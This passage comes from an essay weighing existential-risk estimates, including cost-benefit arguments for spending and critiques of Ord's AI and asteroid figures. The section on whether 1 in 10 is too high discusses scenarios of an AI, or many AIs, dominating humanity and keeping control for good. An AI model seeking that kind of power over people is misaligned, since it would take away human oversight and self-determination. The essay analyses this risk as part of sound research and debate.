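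The 1 in 10 estimate doesn't settle the matter for AI either, because the relevant probability is the chance that the work averts a disaster, not the chance of the disaster itself. Thornley (2026) makes this point with a story in *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* A stranger says that God will toss a coin to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or hell, and offers to help in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50 percent, but the chance that your wallet makes the difference is minute, so it is still a mugging. Someone defending AI safety work therefore has to argue that the work has a reasonable chance of averting the disaster. Thornley thinks this is possible, partly because the field is small and people in it are close to those who make the decisions.

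The $1.8 billion that donors expect to give in 2026 would match the asteroid search's $31,600 per life if it saved about 57,000 lives on average. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, the money would have to lower its probability by about 7 in a million, for instance from 10 percent to 9.9993 percent. This calculation ignores everyone who might live later.

Seven in a million is above Lewis's threshold, and it seems a modest amount for a whole field to achieve in a year. But a person who gave $1,000 of the total would have a proportional share of only about 4 in a trillion. Lewis accepts that anyone can make a sensible effort look Pascalian by dividing it into small enough parts. He roughly estimates that failing to look both ways before crossing a road carries about an 8 in a million risk of serious injury, and nobody thinks that looking is irrational. He suggests asking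 whether the probability reaches 1 in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing up the effort. AI safety passes that test if the 7 in a million figure is right, but no one has measured the field's effect on the risk.

### The case for government spending

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations count for nothing. They think the argument from future lives would justify too much, because if losing those lives would be overwhelmingly bad, governments should demand extreme sacrifices today for minuscule reductions in risk, and voters would never agree to that. Ord disputes this, since one can value future people and still limit what governments may demand, and his own budget targets are hardly extreme.

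Their alternative is the cost-benefit analysis that US agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use Ord's estimates of 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war to calculate a risk of at least 17 percent over a century, or about 1.85 percent per decade. An American's chance of dying in such an event in the next ten years is then about 1 percent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

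They propose a package of measures costing the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. Most of the money would go on preparing for pandemics, including a network to watch wastewater for new pathogens. They assume that the package would cut the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and value the benefit in four steps:

- With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, a catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of Americans, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
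- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
- At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting it at 7 percent a year leaves $646 billion.

The package's benefits exceed its cost by a wide margin, and they still do, at $517 billion, if one counts only Americans already alive. Shulman and Thornley chose cautious inputs throughout. With a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, a more typical value of life and a lower discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

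The obvious objection is that they assumed the 0.1-point reduction in risk. They defend the figure by asking readers to picture a vast number of worlds like ours and agree that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This may well be true, but it is an appeal to plausibility. On their cautious inputs, the package fails the cost-benefit test if the real reduction is below about 0.06 points. A good result for the whole package also doesn't show that each part is worth funding. AI safety and governance would receive up to $10 billion over the decade, or $1 billion a year, and donors already expect to give more than that annual amount in 2026.

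Martin and Pindyck (2015) raised a more general difficulty in *Averting Catastrophes*. A society facing several possible catastrophes should not necessarily avert them all, even if the benefit of averting each one exceeds the cost. Paying for one large project leaves less money for the next and changes how much the next is worth. This matters little for a package that costs $40 billion a year, about 0.13 percent of the US economy, but more for the sums that the Stanford economist Charles Jones considers.

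In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) values a life at $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average American's share of a year's GDP. In most of the cases he modelled, that valuation justified spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on AI risk, again without counting future generations. For the United States, that is more than $310 billion a year, about 170 times what the listed donors expect to give in 2026.

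Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the size of the risk, its timing and how well spending would reduce it. Gilson (2026) reports that the best level of spending averaged slightly more than 8 percent of GDP. In about a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was negligible or spending would not have reduced it.

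## How critics have received the estimates

If the risk from AI is negligible, as it was in some of Jones's simulations, there is little reason to spend money on reducing it. Some critics of *The Precipice* think Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for AI is hundreds of times too high, while others think it is too low. Critics have also questioned his asteroid estimate and his decision to put both estimates in one table. David Thorstad accepts a high total risk for the sake of argument, but argues that this makes reducing the risk less valuable.

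### Whether 1 in 10 is too high for AI

The most detailed case against the AI estimate appeared in 2020 in a critical review on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people looking for the most effective ways to do good. The reviewer split the route to catastrophe into four steps and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones had happened. A commenter who was more worried about AI then filled in the same steps:

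| Step | Reviewer | Commenter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People build AI that outperforms them at essentially everything this century | 50% | 80% |
| It becomes able to dominate humanity | 10% | 5% |
| It has a reason to do so | 10% | 30% |
| It causes extinction or keeps control for good | 10% | 99% |
| All four | 0.05% | about 1.2% |

The reviewer's estimate, 1 in 2,000, is 200 times lower than Ord's. Both gave a 50 percent chance that people will build such an AI, so they disagree only about what happens next. Ord's 20 percent chance of losing control covers the last three steps together. If those steps are equally likely, that works out to about 58 percent for each, compared with the reviewer's 10 percent.

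The reviewer doubted that intelligence alone brings power, since human intelligence has barely changed in 10,000 years while human power has grown enormously through cooperation and accumulated knowledge. Hitler and Stalin, Ord's own examples, took over existing institutions and relied on personal loyalty and fear, which an AI without a body might struggle to inspire. The commenter replied that an AI could deal with people through a screen, as everyone was doing during the pandemic, and that if power depends on some ability other than intelligence, future AI systems might surpass humans at that too.

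The reviewer also thought Ord had assumed an AI that maximises a reward, whereas people often settle for what is good enough. The reviewer added that even an AI that took over might later change its goals and restore people's freedom. The commenter put the chance of such a change below 1 percent, arguing that an AI hostile enough to subjugate humanity would be unlikely to change in humanity's favour.

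The commenter then changed the steps, because the original version imagined a single AI system taking over and the commenter expected many to exist at once. The commenter thought the chance that a large share of them would want power and could seize it together was about 10 percent. The total became 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.99, or about 8 percent, up from about 1 percent. Since describing the takeover differently changed one person's estimate this much, the reviewer's 1 in 2,000 may also depend heavily on the choice of steps.

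Later progress in AI has weakened some of the reviewer's technical objections. The reviewer argued that deep learning systems handle only narrow tasks and do not generalise well, and that success at Atari games meant little because games have a clear score and most real tasks do not. In 2023 the commenter added that ChatGPT had settled the point about scores. The reviewer's doubts about an AI's motives and about permanent control depend less on how fast the technology improves.

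The reviewer also complained that Ord had not explained in the book how he arrived at his numbers. Ord gave part of that explanation in his interview with Wiblin and colleagues.

In 2022 four other critics spent seven weeks looking for flaws in the chapter that contains Ord's table. They distrusted the expert intuition behind the table's estimates. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had found that experts on politics and economics often predict worse than simple rules do, and the critics knew of no evidence that forecasts are useful more than about five years ahead. They disagreed about whether unreliable numbers are better than none. But a government that refuses to estimate a risk still has to decide how much to spend on it, and spending nothing means treating the risk as tiny.

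The team also objected to how Ord used the numbers. His book recommends dividing the world's resources in proportion to each risk's share of the total risk when nobody knows which risks are easier to reduce. The team found no proof of this rule in the book or in what seemed to be the rule's original source. They suspected that AI risk is harder to reduce than the risk from engineered pandemics, because nobody has a precise account of how an AI catastrophe would unfold. They preferred to put more money into resilience, such as supplies of food, water and medicine, which would help in many disasters. This makes sense for an asteroid impact, but stored food would do little against an AI that kept control of the survivors.

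### Forecasts from larger groups, and the view that 1 in 10 is too low

Group forecasts have not shown Ord to be unusually pessimistic. Thorstad reports in *High risk, low reward* that participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks gave a median 19 percent chance of human extinction by 2100. That is slightly above Ord's 1 in 6, even though his figure also covers existential catastrophes other than extinction. But people who attend such a conference are probably more worried than most, and the survey came from the institute where Ord worked, so it is not an independent check.

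Grilo (2022), in *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes*, started from predictions on the forecasting site Metaculus and filled gaps with his own guesses. His estimate for AI matched Ord's to the nearest half order of magnitude (a factor of about three), while his estimates for climate change and engineered diseases were about half an order of magnitude lower. Grilo estimated only extinction, whereas Ord also counted other existential catastrophes, so Grilo's inputs implied at least as much pessimism about AI as Ord's.

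Some readers have asked why Ord's number isn't higher. In the LessWrong forum thread *Why is Toby Ord's likelihood of human extinction due to AI so low?*, one reply cited a survey of people working on long-term AI risk. Their average estimate was closer to Ord's than to the much more pessimistic view at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI risk. The survey probably leans towards high estimates, because most people who thought the danger was negligible would have chosen other jobs, but it does show that Ord was not at the alarmed end of his field.

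A reader can also accept Ord's reasoning but reach a higher estimate by assuming that people will respond less to the danger than he expected.

### Whether the asteroid figure is too high

Grilo later estimated the annual risk of extinction from asteroids and comets at 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Over a century, that comes to about 1 in 450 billion, roughly 450,000 times lower than Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000,000.

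He took the number from Salotti (2022), *Humanity extinction by asteroid impact*, which considers objects about 100 kilometres wide. An asteroid that size, arriving at 30 kilometres per second, would carry enough energy to kill everything on the Earth's surface and boil the top 200 metres of the oceans. No known near-Earth asteroid is anywhere near that big, and a giant one would probably give something like 1,000 years of warning. Salotti therefore treats comets from the edge of the solar system as the greatest threat and calculates their risk for the next century:

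1.5 comets × (100 years ÷ 165,000 years per orbit) × 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ chance of a hit per orbit = 2.2 × 10⁻¹².

The figure of 1.5 is a rough estimate of how many giant comets have orbits that cross Earth's. If the true number were ten times higher, the result would still be about 1/45,000 of Ord's estimate.

The size threshold matters far more. Salotti thinks a 10-kilometre asteroid could threaten large populations but would leave some safe places on Earth. Grilo's figure therefore excludes any extinction risk from impacts of the size that killed the dinosaurs. Ord's figures suggest that a comet of about that size has roughly a 1 in 1.5 million chance of hitting Earth in a century. If such an impact had a 1 percent chance of causing extinction, as Newberry assumed for asteroids, the risk would be 1 in 150 million. That is about 3,000 times Grilo's figure, but still only 1/150 of Ord's.

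Grilo's total is right only if humanity's chance of dying out after a 10-kilometre impact is less than about 1 in 300,000, and nobody has evidence good enough to justify that much confidence. Ord's figure requires that nearly every such impact permanently ruin humanity's prospects, or that smaller objects add a good deal to the risk. It is probably too high as an estimate of extinction alone.

Ord was estimating a wider range of outcomes, including a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. He told Grilo that for some other risks, including nuclear war and supervolcanoes, he had assumed that extinction and collapse contributed similar amounts to the total. If he did the same for impacts, the total would be only about double the extinction risk, which explains little of the gap.

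Grilo thinks that even human extinction would rarely be an existential catastrophe, because another intelligent species could evolve. He assumes this would take 132 million years on average and that Earth will stay habitable for another billion years. The chance that no such species appears in time is then e^(−1,000/132), or about 0.05 percent. Grilo's view conflicts with Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, which concerns humanity's potential. The 132-million-year figure is also a guess based on the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out.

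Another forum user objected that Grilo's similarly tiny estimate for nuclear war did not allow enough for the chance that his model was wrong, since giving even a little weight to a more pessimistic model would raise the estimate enormously. Grilo answered that a model deserves less weight if its predictions are implausible. He also noted that 10 of 161 participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest, had put the risk of nuclear extinction by 2100 at exactly zero.

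For asteroids, the objection applies mainly to whether people would survive an impact. Salotti could compare the impact rate estimated from craters on the Moon with the rate from telescope surveys, but nobody has a comparable check on how people would cope with years of darkness. Even if there were only a 1 in 1,000 chance that Newberry is right to put the chance of extinction from a 10-kilometre comet at 1 percent, and otherwise no chance of extinction, the risk from these comets would be three times Grilo's entire estimate.

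Humanity's survival so far can't settle the dispute over asteroid risk. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the long record of the genus *Homo* to put the total natural extinction risk at probably less than 1 in 8,700 per century, but that limit is well above both Ord's asteroid estimate and Grilo's.

### Precision and anchoring

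Stern (2023), in *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction this century?*, called Ord's total "quite a specific number, and an alarming one". The Australian politician Andrew Leigh had recently cited it in a speech. Stern's title applies the figure to human extinction, but Ord's 1 in 6 was for existential catastrophe, which also includes futures in which people survive.

A forum user asked in a 2020 post whether Ord's margin of error, a factor of 3 in either direction, was too narrow. Rounding a number to the nearest power of ten changes it by a factor of at most about 3.2, so Ord was in effect claiming to have the order of magnitude right. That is a strong claim about AI, because the true risk can't be more than ten times his estimate of 1 in 10 but could be hundreds of times lower. His margin extends down only to about 3 percent, which excludes even the 2 percent that he did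 not consider unreasonable.

The post's writer also worried that readers would anchor on the table, starting from Ord's numbers and adjusting them too little. The writer admitted to moving a long way towards Ord's views just from learning what they were. Anchoring makes later agreement hard to interpret, because ten people who say 10 percent after reading Ord have not made ten independent estimates. The writer was still glad Ord had published the table, because it let people see exactly where they disagreed with him, and went on to build a database of other people's estimates.

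Ord defines his probabilities as the degree of belief humanity should have, given its best evidence. In that sense, readers can compare the asteroid and AI estimates, which are the same kind of number. But his table doesn't show how much evidence supports each estimate or what would change it.

The comparison between AI and asteroids is only as reliable as the weaker of the two estimates. With the forum reviewer's estimate of 1 in 2,000 for AI, the ratio of AI risk to asteroid risk falls from 100,000 to 500. A table column giving a range and the kind of evidence behind each estimate would have helped.

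### Whether high risk weakens the case for reducing it

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) argues that people who think existential risk is very high should place less value on reducing it, not more. He is challenging the claim that reducing this risk has astronomical value because humanity's future could be so long.

Thorstad begins with a simple model in which every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*, and every century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, *v*. He credits the model to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, although Adamczewski has said that it is Ord's alone and that a short version appears in an appendix to *The Precipice*.

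The expected value of the future is the value of each century multiplied by the chance of surviving it:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20 percent per century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1 percent, it is worth 999.

Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave later risks alone. Their chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. If they survive, they get this century's value plus the expected value of everything after it:

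v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r

The benefit is therefore:

(f × r) × (v/r) = f × v

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century, whether the risk is 20 percent or 2 percent, because a higher risk gives people more danger to remove but shortens the future they are saving by the same proportion. Even removing this century's risk entirely is worth only one century, which a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog called "Nothing to sneeze at, but hardly astronomical".

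If the total risk is 1 in 6, eliminating the AI risk Ord estimates would remove about 60 percent of it and be worth 0.6 centuries. Eliminating the asteroid risk he estimates would be worth about six millionths of a century. Both kinds of work are worth less under this model, but eliminating the AI risk is still worth 100,000 times as much as eliminating the asteroid risk.

High risk weakens the case for reducing it more if people can remove only a fixed number of percentage points. Removing one percentage point is worth 0.05 centuries when the risk is 20 percent and 0.5 centuries when it is 2 percent. Thorstad also considers the possibility that later centuries are more valuable. If their value grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, a 10 percent cut in this century's risk is worth half as much as the present century when the risk is 20 percent, and 50 times as much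 when it is 0.2 percent.

The usual way out is the "time of perils", an idea associated with the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, risk is high now because people have become powerful faster than they have become wise, but it will fall steeply if they survive the next few centuries. Ord's book takes this view. Thorstad calculates what a 10 percent cut in this century's risk would then be worth, if the risk is 20 percent per century until the danger passes:

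| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.6 centuries | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 centuries | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 centuries | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The value of reducing existential risk can be very large, but only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is tiny. Thorstad doubts that anyone has given good reasons to expect both.

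Ord hopes that humanity will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that a country with 5 percent of the world's population already has a stake in protecting those people, so uniting the world would make the problem at most 20 times more important to that country. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but natural hazards make up little of Ord's estimate of total risk.

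Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that as societies grow richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. Thorstad objects that the largest risks come from new technology rather than consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous too. His example is that asteroid deflection could be misused.

Thorstad's argument has a large gap, however. In a footnote, he sets aside the possibility that AI itself will end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single system able to manage the other risks. This may be the most important case, since Ord rates AI as the largest risk. When Thorstad posted *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter argued that AI could be a danger humanity faces only once, because the first superhuman AI, if it were safe, could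 help stop a dangerous one that came later.

Other commenters objected to the assumption of constant risk. If humanity is still here in 79 centuries, the most likely explanation is that the risk was lower than people had thought, not that humanity kept getting lucky. One commenter compared this to a sports team that was expected to win 30 percent of its games but won more than half, and so was probably better than people had realised. The argument is a good reason to expect low risk in the worlds where humanity survives, but it doesn't make survival through the present century any more likely.

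Another commenter pointed out that Thorstad's conclusion holds only if we are nearly certain that humanity will never reach a safe state. The table's figures support this. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.01 percent, and a 99 percent chance that it stays at 20 percent forever. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 1.7 centuries, 17 times as much as in the simple model. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's similar view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving a billion years.

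Thorstad answered that his critics should write down explicit models of how the risk would fall. He said the risk generally has to keep falling at least exponentially, and quickly enough, for humanity to have any chance of surviving indefinitely. He also conceded that his paper can be read as giving people who think current risk is high a reason to believe in a time of perils. Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, has since extended the model to cover more complicated paths of risk and effects that last for different lengths of time.
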